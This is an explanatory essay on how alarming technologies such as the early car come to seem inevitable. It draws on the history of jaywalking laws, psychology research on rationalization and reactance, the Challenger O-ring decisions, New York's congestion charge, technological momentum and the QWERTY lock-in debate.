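# Why technologies shift from seeming unsustainable to seeming inevitable

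## What does it mean for a technology to seem unsustainable and later inevitable?

Some technologies cause alarm as they spread, and for a time many people think the technologies cannot go on as they are. Decades later, people may say that nobody could have stopped them. This change matters to governments as well as historians, because voters and officials who think a technology is unstoppable have little reason to try to stop it.

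A technology seems unsustainable when people widely judge that it cannot continue in its present form because of its harm, its cost or public opposition. They may still want to keep the technology in some form. Most of the Americans who protested against cars around 1920, for example, wanted slower cars rather than a ban. A technology seems inevitable when people believe, rightly or wrongly, that nobody can stop it or substantially redirect it. Normalization is the process by which something that once alarmed people comes to seem ordinary to them.

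Saying that the public has "accepted" a technology conflates three things that can change independently: whether people think the technology is good, what society would lose in money, jobs and habits by giving it up or changing it, and whether people believe anyone could do so. A pedestrian in Los Angeles in 1926 might have hated cars and felt sure that nobody would ever slow them, even though the city could still have done so with fairly little loss. A survey of approval would have recorded his hostility, but a count of protests would have missed it. Of the three, only the loss to society doesn't depend on what people think, and people can badly overestimate or underestimate it.

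### Four routes from alarm to acceptance

A society can get from the first judgement to the second in at least four ways.

| Route | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The technology or its rules become safer or more useful, and acceptance grows for that reason. | Did the harm fall, or the usefulness rise, before opinion softened? |
| Habituation | People grow familiar with a risk that has not fallen. | Did opinion soften while the harm held steady or grew? |
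| Entrenchment | People, firms and laws come to depend on the technology. | Would removal cost much more now than when people first objected? |
| Resignation | People stop resisting because resistance seems useless, and go on disapproving. | Would those who have fallen silent still vote to stop it if they thought the vote would work? |

Repair and habituation both raise approval, but only repair gives people a good reason to worry less. Entrenchment makes a technology harder to remove, whatever people think of it. With resignation, people stop believing the technology can be removed but still disapprove of it, at least at first. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people then rationalize, finding merits in what they expect to have to live with. Several of these processes can happen at once, so the tests distinguish causes rather than assign each technology to a single category.

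The four routes rest on an older dispute about whether any technology is really unstoppable. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traced the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you "society with the feudal lord". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguished a strong form, in which the logic of technology determines social change, from a weaker one, in which society can resist but technical momentum has more influence. The main rival view is that social choices shape technology. The sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) gave an influential version in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, arguing that different social groups understand the same device differently (interpretative flexibility) until some closure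 mechanism settles the matter. Jedlička also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through. Strict determinists are hard to find among scholars. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, thought it uncertain whether any exist outside popular media, and preferred to study determinism as a habit of mind among citizens, for whom "can" comes to imply "ought".

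### The car in American cities

The car is a good case for the four tests because the change took about twenty years and newspapers documented it extensively. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) begins around 1910, when most people, including many motorists, would have agreed that streets were not for fast driving. Pedestrians crossed where they liked, children played in the roadway, and in 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour. People bought cars because they were faster than horses, so a motorist who used a car as its maker intended was misusing the street by the custom of the time.

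Annual US road deaths rose from 1,599 in 1910 to 12,155 in 1920, while registered vehicles rose from 468,500 to 9.2 million, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). By 1923, annual deaths had reached 17,870. By Norton's figures, about three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. The reporter Jesse Dukes said in *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible radio episode, that half of the pedestrians killed in cities were children under sixteen.

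City people blamed drivers. Safety parades had floats showing cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to their children. Juries tended to make the motorist pay no matter who was at fault. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton quotes a New York traffic judge who held in 1923 that nobody had "any inherent right to run an automobile at all". A reader of the *St. Louis Star* thought it might be necessary to organize an "antiautomobile league".

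Cincinnati came closest to acting on the anger. In 1917 the city had set speed limits of 8 miles per hour downtown and 15 in residential districts, and in return pedestrians were to keep to pavements and crossings, but drivers generally ignored the limits. In June 1922 a citizens' committee proposed fitting every car in the city with a governor that would hold it to 25 miles per hour. Norton reports that 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed the petitions. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that in November 1923 the ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012.

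Money is part of the reason two-thirds of that support vanished. One manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, paid for the entire $1,392.66 campaign for the ordinance, while 2,200 donors gave $7,365.50 to defeat it. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed it. Opponents had one sound technical objection, that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill at any speed. Most of the other arguments Cincinnati Magazine records were about the cost of the rule rather than the deaths: property values would fall, insurance rates would soar, and the ordinance would build "a wall around the city". Motorists were still a minority of city residents, so many voters without a car very probably voted no. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the 42,000 signatures may have reflected only a dislike of speeding.

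The vote frightened the car trade, which called itself "motordom", into organizing. Its leaders had already seen that they needed to change people's idea of what streets were for. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had warned in 1920 of "almost unbearable restrictions" unless city people learned that streets were for vehicles. Rules alone did not teach them this. Kansas City had passed an early ordinance against "jay walking", as Cincinnati Magazine's *Cincinnati Surrendered To The Automobile When Jaywalking Was Outlawed* recounts, but a safety expert there reported in 1920 that women had turned their parasols on the policemen who tried to enforce it, and the police gave up.

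Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone too rustic to know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking and that "conditions have changed!" In New York, a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown from behind to make a crowd laugh at him. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented manufacturers, also tried to influence newspaper coverage. It gave reporters blank accident forms, drew its own conclusions about blame from the completed ones, and sent back statistics to print. Its spokesman, George Graham, had announced the conclusions before any forms came in.

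Los Angeles then made jaywalking illegal. A traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft an ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. Pedestrians downtown had to keep to the crosswalks and obey signals or face fines. At first, police blew whistles at offenders instead of arresting them, so that passers-by would stare. The code became a model for cities across the country, and Norton judges that by 1930 most people agreed "readily or grudgingly" that streets were chiefly for motor vehicles.

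Improved safety cannot easily explain why anger at cars faded after 1923. Deaths per 100 million miles of travel fell by 29 per cent between 1923 and 1929, from 21.02 to 14.97, but the rate had already more than halved between 1909 and 1923, while the anger was growing. Pedestrians also did not experience the danger as a rate per mile. Americans drove well over twice as many miles in 1929 as in 1923, and yearly deaths rose by two-thirds, to 29,592. Improved usefulness is a more plausible explanation, since the extra driving suggests that owners found more and more to do with a car. The great gains in safety came later, with a rate of 5.06 in 1960 and 1.19 in 2024, long after the question of whom the street was for had been settled.

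The case passes the test for habituation, because car deaths in Cincinnati rose from 103 in the year of the vote to 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934 while opinion moved in the car's favor. Norton notes that the word "jaywalker" became less harsh with frequent use, and schoolchildren of the 1920s learned the new rules as the ordinary ones. But familiarity doesn't fully describe what happened, because motordom worked to change whom people blamed for the deaths. If a death is the victim's own fault, it gives no reason to restrict cars. This kind of persuasion can move a society along any of the four routes, so it is worth asking in every case who was doing the persuading.

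Entrenchment played a limited role at first. Registered vehicles rose from 15.1 million in 1923 to 26.7 million in 1929, and every new owner stood to lose from strict rules. But most of the highways and parking lots that make cars so hard to remove today came later. Norton's central claim is that people had to come to see the street as a place for cars before engineers could rebuild the city around cars.

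Pedestrians also showed clear signs of resignation, giving up their claim to the street without changing their minds about it. Where Los Angeles had no signals, the traffic code let pedestrians stop cars by raising a hand, but hardly anyone tried because "no pedestrian believed" the cars would stop, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Many people kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe, regardless of the law.

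Other historians give the public more credit for the change. Scott Bottles, writing on Los Angeles, concluded that "the public decided" for the car over mass transit, and John Rae wrote of a love affair with the car. Norton replies that the change was neither a natural evolution nor the choice of a democratic majority. The evidence for an organized campaign is strong and includes the sums involved and the speeches made. The evidence for what ordinary people thought is thinner, since it comes from letters, editorials and courtrooms. In the one large vote on record, the motorists won by more than six to one. Norton's account explains well how the car's supporters won the argument, but it cannot show how many people needed persuading.

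### The regulatory window

A regulatory window is a limited period in which a new rule is politically possible and would still be effective. These two conditions tend not to hold at the same time, because early on nobody knows enough about the harm, and later the technology is too entrenched to change. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In Cincinnati in 1923, requiring speed governors on cars would still have been effective, apart from the problem of hills, because nobody had yet built the city around fast cars. It is harder to say whether the rule was politically possible. The proposal reached the ballot but lost heavily, and the attempt did much to close the window because it led the industry to organize. Support among police lasted longer. In a survey published in the magazine *American City* in 1926, 318 police chiefs favoured governors and 161 opposed them, though the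 speeds they had in mind averaged about 35 miles per hour.

### What would count against the pattern

The car went from seeming unsustainable to seeming inevitable, but people tell its story because it succeeded. A fair test of whether technologies generally follow this path has to start with a list of technologies that alarmed people, whether or not they are still in use. If many of them were banned or tightly limited, the generalization fails, even if it describes the surviving technologies well. Dotson makes a similar point about the stronger belief that whatever can be built will be. That belief would require every feasible invention to come into use, and many promising ones did not.

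Cases in the opposite order, where people first took a technology's spread for granted and later judged that it could not go on, would also count against the sequence. So would a technology that stopped spreading after people came to think it unstoppable. If repairs that reduced the danger turned out to explain most of the acceptance, the sequence would still hold but would no longer be interesting, because people would only have noticed that the technology had become safer.

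It also matters who calls a technology inevitable. A car dealer told city people that "the automobile is here to stay" while they were still arguing over who the streets belonged to. If mainly sellers make such claims and everyone else still considers the matter open, the public's judgement has not changed.

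## Why do people come to accept what they first objected to?

Resignation like that of the Los Angeles pedestrians may not last. People can find it uncomfortable to go on hating something they cannot change, and may ease the discomfort by rationalizing: they come to think better of it because they are stuck with it, although they have learned nothing new about it.

Approval rises after a new law or machine arrives, but polls alone cannot show whether people discovered real benefits or rationalized the change. The same uncertainty applies when people warm to self-driving cars after a ride, or to AI after using it. Experiments can separate the two explanations because an experimenter can change how stuck people feel with something while keeping everything else the same.

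### Liking what seems likely

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people start to rationalize an outcome before it happens. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave a short questionnaire to 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a Palo Alto shopping mall and on the Stanford campus. Each copy opened with one of five forecasts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush, and credited it to an expert group with an excellent record. People then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

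Republicans rated each candidate, Bush or Gore, higher the more likely he seemed to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances shrank and Bush slightly higher as his chances grew, though the shift toward Bush fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Ratings by people without a party did not change. The paper's title calls these patterns "sour grapes", running down what one probably won't get, and "sweet lemons", finding merits in what one probably will. Someone who dislikes a technology but expects it to spread is in the "sweet lemons" situation.

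The researchers acknowledged that election forecasts are a flawed test, because people also learn from them how others mean to vote and may simply follow the crowd. So Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or small. Since the trustees would decide, students could not learn from the odds what other students wanted.

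Students rated a large rise as less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large cut as less attractive when it was less likely. The odds did not affect their ratings of small changes. People therefore seem to rationalize only when they have something at stake, which fits the indifference of the people without a party. Students always preferred a cut to a rise, so the odds only softened their view of the rise. The printed statistics imply that the pattern in which likelihood matters only for large changes accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. This effect is modest, and the researchers measured it minutes after people read the odds, so the study could not show whether it lasted.

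### The day a change takes effect

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, tested the idea on real events in three field studies. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she predicted that people would rationalize a change more once it was in force than when they merely expected it.

Laurin used Facebook advertisements to recruit San Francisco residents before and after the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began viewed it more favorably than those who answered on the Tuesday before, and saw it as less of an inconvenience and less of a threat to people's rights, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. This is the weakest of the three studies because the two groups were different people, and because a few days may be enough to discover that life without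 bottled water is easy, which would be ordinary learning.

A new Ontario law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin asked 248 smokers how much of their smoking they did in particular places, and later asked again. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that smokers surveyed again just before the law took effect repeated their first estimates, while those surveyed afterward lowered their estimates for the places now off limits. Laurin thinks they remembered smoking less in those places so that the law would seem less of a burden. They may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher about a habit that had just become illegal.

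The third and best study is Laurin's, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 621 Americans in December 2016, again in the week before Donald Trump's inauguration, and again within three days after it. She registered her design and analysis in advance. Participants were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes after the inauguration as in the week and month before. The shift also appeared among people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought Trump had performed badly at the ceremony. It seemed to come from a growing sense that the presidency was real. Experience of the presidency is unlikely to explain the shift, since nobody could have benefited much within three days. But the surveys stopped then, so they can't show whether the shift lasted, and it would matter much less to politics if it faded within a month.

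Laurin concluded that polls taken before a new policy takes effect will overestimate how much opposition remains afterward. Such polls would also overestimate lasting opposition to a technology if people experience its arrival as they experience the start of a law. That is very uncertain, because a technology seldom arrives on a single date.

### Certain rules and avoidable ones

Social psychologists have also long found evidence of the opposite response, called reactance. It is the urge to win back a freedom that somebody has taken or threatened, and it makes the freedom seem more valuable than before. A smoker who hears of a coming ban may rationalize it, or may start to value smoking on patios more. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

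In one experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely take effect. A third read that the change would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who were told the change was certain liked lower limits more, and those who were told it was only probable liked them less. Only students who drove often showed these differences, with standardized effects of about 0.4 in each direction.

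One objection is that a law sure to pass may simply sound like a better law. One study tested this by telling 258 US residents about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. The ban was described the same way in both cases. Americans facing a certain ban at home cared less about phoning while driving than Americans reading about a certain ban in India. When the ban at home might still fail, they cared more, whether the chance of failure was quite small or reasonable.

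If people accept what they think is certain and resist what they think is avoidable, then persuading them that a technology is unstoppable changes what they want, as well as discouraging them from protesting. The change could reverse. Laurin and colleagues suggested that citizens who rationalize a regime they think is permanent may turn on it after seeing a similar regime fall. Similarly, if one country successfully banned a supposedly unstoppable technology, people elsewhere might turn against it.

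However, the two sets of experiments do not fit together as neatly as the 2012 paper implies. Kay and colleagues found students softening towards a tuition rise that was only 80 per cent likely, while the Americans who thought a phone ban very likely hardened against it. This may be partly because the tuition study had no group that was given no odds, so it shows only that students minded a likely rise less than an unlikely one. A tuition rise is also a cost, and perhaps people do not feel it as a lost freedom. Until somebody runs the two designs side by side, it remains open whether acceptance grows steadily with perceived likelihood or comes only when people think the outcome is certain. If it grows steadily, sellers of a technology would gain whenever people came to think its adoption more likely. Otherwise, they would need people to believe it was certain.

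### Failed replications and contrary cases

The 2012 experiments were small, with about 25 students per group in the first, and several of their results are close to the conventional significance threshold of p = 0.05. Findings like these often fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences (2026)* retested 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 151 of them (55 per cent) replicated. The typical effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Both of Laurin's papers date from those years, so without other evidence, a fair starting estimate is that any one result in them has roughly even odds of replicating.

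Much of the background to this research comes from cognitive dissonance, the theory that people change their attitudes to fit their own behavior. Part of that theory has failed a large test. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays, most of them arguing against their own views. The theory predicts that people who felt free to refuse will shift their attitudes more than people who did not, but they didn't. Writing such an essay did shift attitudes compared with writing a neutral one. The result is only indirect evidence against the idea that people rationalize outcomes imposed on them, because no individual chooses an election result or a tuition rise set by trustees.

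The 2020 American presidential election is a harder case for rationalization. In *When election expectations fail*, Grant, Flores and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,236 Americans after the vote, randomly assigning them to answer either while the outcome was unknown or after news organizations had declared Joe Biden the winner. The parties' views of whether the election was legitimate moved further apart as the outcome became clear, whereas rationalization predicts that the losers' views would move closer to the winners'. Laurin and colleagues could reply that the result wasn't certain to many Republicans, who thought it might still be overturned. That may be true, but a theory that can explain both outcomes needs to predict in advance who will regard a matter as settled.

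Some evidence for reactance is also weak. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, an experiment with about 110 people, neither of two mandatory versions of an environmental initiative provoked significantly more reactance than a voluntary version, though a sample of that size could easily miss a real effect.

### Hearing about a wrong again and again

People can lose their anger because they feel stuck, but also because they have heard about a wrong before. In laboratory experiments, Daniel Effron, a psychologist at London Business School, has found that people judge a wrong less harshly when they have already read about it, which he calls the moral repetition effect. The readings in those experiments were only minutes apart. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) tested the effect in daily life by texting 607 American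 adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals.

After 15 days, participants rated wrongs they had already seen in headlines as less unethical than new ones. Reduced anger seems to explain this. Vanderbilt University (2023), where two of the three researchers worked, reported that repeated headlines made people less angry, and that the less angry they were, the less unethical they judged the act. Each repetition had a smaller effect than the one before. People judged the acts less harshly even though they found the repeated headlines more believable.

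Repetition can habituate people to a technology that does steady harm, even if no one campaigns for it and they don't depend on it. American newspapers reported car deaths throughout the 1920s, and readers may have grown less angry from the repetition alone, though motordom was also teaching them to blame the victims. Still, the experiment lasted about two weeks, its participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks, and its headlines concerned companies they probably had no dealings with. A parent whose child walks to school past fast cars has more at stake, and the study doesn't show whether repetition would dull that parent's anger too.

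### How engineers got used to burnt seals

Experts can get used to a danger too, and their written records let others trace the change almost month by month. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds into flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven aboard. She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible follows, and the departure becomes the new standard.

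The shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. Under the original design, no hot gas was supposed to reach the rings. In 1977, tests showed that pressure at ignition bent the joint slightly open, although the engineers had expected it to close tighter. Some NASA engineers thought the design unacceptable. After small changes and more tests, they and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, agreed that the joint would hold.

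On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned away part of one primary ring, which broke the original standard. In tests, the engineers found that a ring with nearly twice as much material missing would still seal, so they concluded that they had a safety margin. In December 1982 NASA formally recorded that it could not rely on the second ring as a backup, but the flights continued. Erosion returned on several flights in 1984. By then the engineers could explain it and had a figure for how much material a ring could lose, so they treated damage within that limit as normal.

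The damage grew worse in 1985. After a cold launch in January, inspectors found that soot had blown past primary rings. On a flight that April, hot gas burned through the primary ring in a nozzle joint and began to erode the backup. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches but waived it for each flight that followed.

The night before Challenger's launch, forecasters predicted temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings would be at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was weak by the standards both sides had used for years, since gas had also blown past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers conferred, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The charts they discussed that evening covered only flights with damage. The presidential commission that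 investigated the accident later added the flights without damage, and the pattern became plain. Rings had been damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66 degrees or above and on all four launches at 63 degrees or below.

Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. She came to think that they had mostly followed the rules, but that the rules had changed with each decision. Others, including engineers who had argued against the launch, put more of the blame on pressure from managers that night. Both accounts can be true, because years of accepted damage had already weakened the evidence against launching when managers applied the pressure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, had objected to the reasoning itself. He argued that the designers never meant the rings to erode, so erosion was a sign of trouble and could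 not provide a margin of safety.

Unlike the students facing a tuition rise, the engineers did not feel stuck with the rings; they could have demanded a redesign, and some did. They accepted the risk because each successful flight seemed to show that it was small. One disaster is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since organizations that tolerate a fault without disaster rarely get written about. But NASA repeated the pattern. Foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank on flight after flight, the agency came to treat it as a maintenance matter, and in 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia.

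### New York's congestion charge

People's tendency to adjust favors restrictions as much as it favors whoever builds and sells new things. In *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) combined survey data from 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments on 4,629 more, and found more reactance to planned rules than to rules already in force. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands.

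They attribute the change to a shift in attention. Before a rule begins, people think about what they personally will lose, and afterwards they think more about what society gains. Stressing the social gains in advance reduced the reactance. But according to Becker (2025), the "after" group had only read that a rule had been running for a year and had not lived under it, so experienced benefit cannot explain their answers. Participants could still reasonably infer that a rule that had lasted a year had probably not caused a catastrophe.

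Support for real policies does not always grow after they are introduced. *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions*, which covers British measures such as lower speed limits and streets closed to cars, found that support sometimes rose after introduction, but not in every social group, and the data were limited. *Public acceptability of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* found that support for Britain's levy on sugary drinks stood at 68 to 70 per cent from 2017 to 2019 and did not change significantly. The government had announced the levy 20 months before the first of those surveys, so any softening of opposition may already have happened. *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior* found that people in England who became more supportive of the charge on plastic bags also tended to become more supportive of charges for plastic bottles and excess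 packaging. Those other charges did not exist, so people had no need to rationalize them, and rationalization probably does not fully explain the change.

New York City's charge on driving into central Manhattan is a closely watched recent test. Before it began, the Association for Psychological Science used Laurin's work to predict that drivers would come to see the fee at least slightly more favorably, whatever it did to their commutes. In April 2024, when the charge was going to be $15, a Siena College poll found New York State voters against the plan by 63 per cent to 25. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it that June and revived it in November at $9. In December, Siena found 51 per cent against and 29 per cent in favor. Opposition had fallen by 12 points before anyone had paid, and the lower price is an obvious reason.

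New York City's congestion charge began on 5 January 2025. In March, Siena found that about 40 per cent of the state's voters wanted to end it and 33 per cent wanted to keep it, while among city voters about 42 per cent wanted to keep it and 35 per cent wanted to end it. But when Quinnipiac University asked city voters the same month whether they supported or opposed the charge, 54 per cent opposed it and 41 per cent supported it. The results depend heavily on the question, because somebody who never wanted the charge may still prefer keeping it to scrapping it now that the cameras are up. Opinion did soften, especially in the city, but it is uncertain by how much.

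City residents also had good reasons to soften toward the charge. The transit agency counted about a tenth fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year than it would have expected without the charge, and *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook and colleagues, 2025) found that traffic there sped up by more than a tenth. Rationalization can't account for these changes in traffic. The charge was also never the certain, permanent rule that Laurin and colleagues would expect people to come to accept, since the federal government withdrew its approval that February and the dispute went to the courts.

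To tell how much of the change in opinion came from the charge's results, someone would have to survey the same people before and after it began, asking what they believed about its effects and what they thought of it. *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) came close to this with surveys from Gothenburg, Sweden, which introduced a charge in 2013. Support rose there too, but people's beliefs about the charge's effects had not changed enough to explain the rise. The paper attributes it mainly to status quo bias, a preference for whatever arrangement is already in place. If New Yorkers are like the people of Gothenburg, much of the softening in their views would have happened even if traffic had barely improved.

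## What makes a technology hard to remove once it has spread?

A technology becomes entrenched as people build more around it that would be lost if it were removed. A society that gives up a technology loses the good it does, along with machines that have no other use, skills that employers no longer want, and laws that assume the technology is there. New York could end its congestion charge by switching off the cameras and giving up the revenue, however much people had come to like it, but it could not end its use of electricity that way, even if every resident voted to. The difference lies in how much the city would lose and has little to do with attitudes.

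### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes explained how technologies become entrenched in *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1930. He treated electric power as one system that included utility companies, banks, regulators and university departments as well as turbines and high-voltage lines. These parts grew together. Utilities needed engineers, so universities trained them, and the graduates knew how to extend the kind of system they had studied. Manufacturers built factories for specialized equipment and needed utilities to keep buying it. General Electric used a finance company to fund utilities that bought its machines. Hughes called the resulting inertia technological momentum. According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he meant that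 a widely used technology becomes difficult to displace, even though its early path was open.

Electricity supply could develop in very different ways. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single system with a few large stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations, ten frequencies and 24 distribution voltages, so a Londoner's home and office might run on quite different supplies. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) attributed this fragmentation to Parliament, whose laws from 1882 onward confined supply within local government boundaries, and not to any fault in British engineering.

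Momentum can also carry a system into uses nobody planned. During the First World War, the German chemical firm BASF built large plants that used very high temperatures and pressures to make nitrogen compounds for fertilizer and explosives. After the war, the plants could make more than customers wanted, and many of the engineers had too little work. In *Technological Momentum* (1994), Hughes described how managers looked for other products that suited the same equipment and skills. They started with methanol, then moved to gasoline made from coal, which became BASF's largest research investment of the Weimar years. The Nazi government later contracted for large amounts of this gasoline.

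People sometimes build a technology's momentum on purpose. When the Second World War ended, leading scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the United States to stop making atomic bombs after the first few. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, instead expanded the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, persuaded General Electric to operate the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and paid for new laboratories and university research. By 1947 many institutions had a stake in the program continuing.

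Hughes thought that society shapes young systems and that mature systems increasingly shape society, though he insisted that momentum is "not irresistible". But momentum is a metaphor with no unit of measurement, so a historian can always say afterward that a system that survived had plenty of it.

### Increasing returns

Many technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns, and this can entrench them. Sometimes engineers learn from use and improve the design, and sometimes users gain from making the same choice as others. For example, the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* notes that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur asked what happens when two technologies with increasing returns compete.

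Suppose half of all buyers, the A fans, start out valuing technology A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half, the B fans, value A at 8 and B at 10. Each buyer who adopts a technology raises its value by 0.1 for all later buyers. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, take whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. If the two are worth the same, they take their original favorite.

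At first, all buyers follow their own taste. A buyer who prefers B chooses A instead once 8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) is greater than 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B), which happens when A leads by more than 20 adopters.

| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Value of A to a B fan | Value of B to a B fan | B fan chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 50 | 40 | 13 | 14 | B |
| 60 | 40 | 14 | 14 | B (tie) |
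| 61 | 40 | 14.1 | 14 | A |
| 140 | 40 | 22 | 14 | A |

Once A is 21 buyers ahead, everyone chooses A, including B fans, so its lead keeps growing. Arthur called this lock-in. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like a running count of heads minus tails, and one technology is certain to get 21 ahead eventually. This takes 441 buyers on average (21 squared). At the start, A and B have an even chance of winning. If A fans happen to arrive early and put A ten ahead, A's chance rises to about 74 per cent, although buyers' tastes are still evenly split. Economists call a process path-dependent when, as here, its outcome depends on the order of early events.

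The same arithmetic shows how large a subsidy is needed to reverse the outcome. When A leads by 21, a subsidy to B of just over 0.1 per buyer brings the B fans back. When A leads by 100, the subsidy must exceed 8 to win back the B fans and 12 to win over the A fans as well. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favorite should support it at the start. Later, small subsidies to the losing technology have no effect, and a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the winner.

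Lock-in can leave later buyers worse off. Suppose everyone initially values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of A or 0.2 to the value of B. The first buyer takes A, everyone after does the same, and B never improves. After 100 buyers, A is worth 20 to the next one, but B would be worth 28 if those 100 had chosen it instead. Each buyer still chose sensibly, because none would have gained by going first with B.

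These results depend on returns that keep growing. Where returns diminish, as with hydroelectric dams that use up the best sites first, the market settles into a predictable split. If improvement tails off, both technologies can survive. In Arthur's model, buyers also cannot wait or forecast what others will do, and no company owns A or B and cuts the price to win early customers.

### The QWERTY dispute

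Economists' debate over whether markets lock in to worse technologies has focused largely on typewriters. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that markets do lock in this way. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. In 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars, and some had a home row of DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

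David attributed QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which typists developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that offices had. Manufacturers could switch their machines to QWERTY cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive. David concluded that the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited the layout that August Dvorak patented in 1932 and US Navy experiments in the 1940s, in which the gains from Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

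*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. According to a critique archived on Yarchive, the Navy's two groups of typists were not comparable. The testers also measured the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training but averaged the QWERTY group's first four and last four days, which would shrink the QWERTY group's measured gain. Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. The encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that his typists needed 100 hours to regain their old speed on Dvorak, and that further training gave them no advantage over equally able typists training on QWERTY.

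The 100 hours needed to retrain a typist make the larger claims for Dvorak hard to believe. Apple advertised the layout in the 1980s as 20 to 40 per cent faster. A typist who became 20 per cent faster would finish 600 hours of work in 500, and so would make up the retraining time within months. David argued that employers might not pay for retraining because the typist could then leave for another firm. Typists also had little reason to pay for it themselves while offices owned only QWERTY machines. Computer users can now change the layout in their settings, which mostly removes that obstacle, but few people switch.

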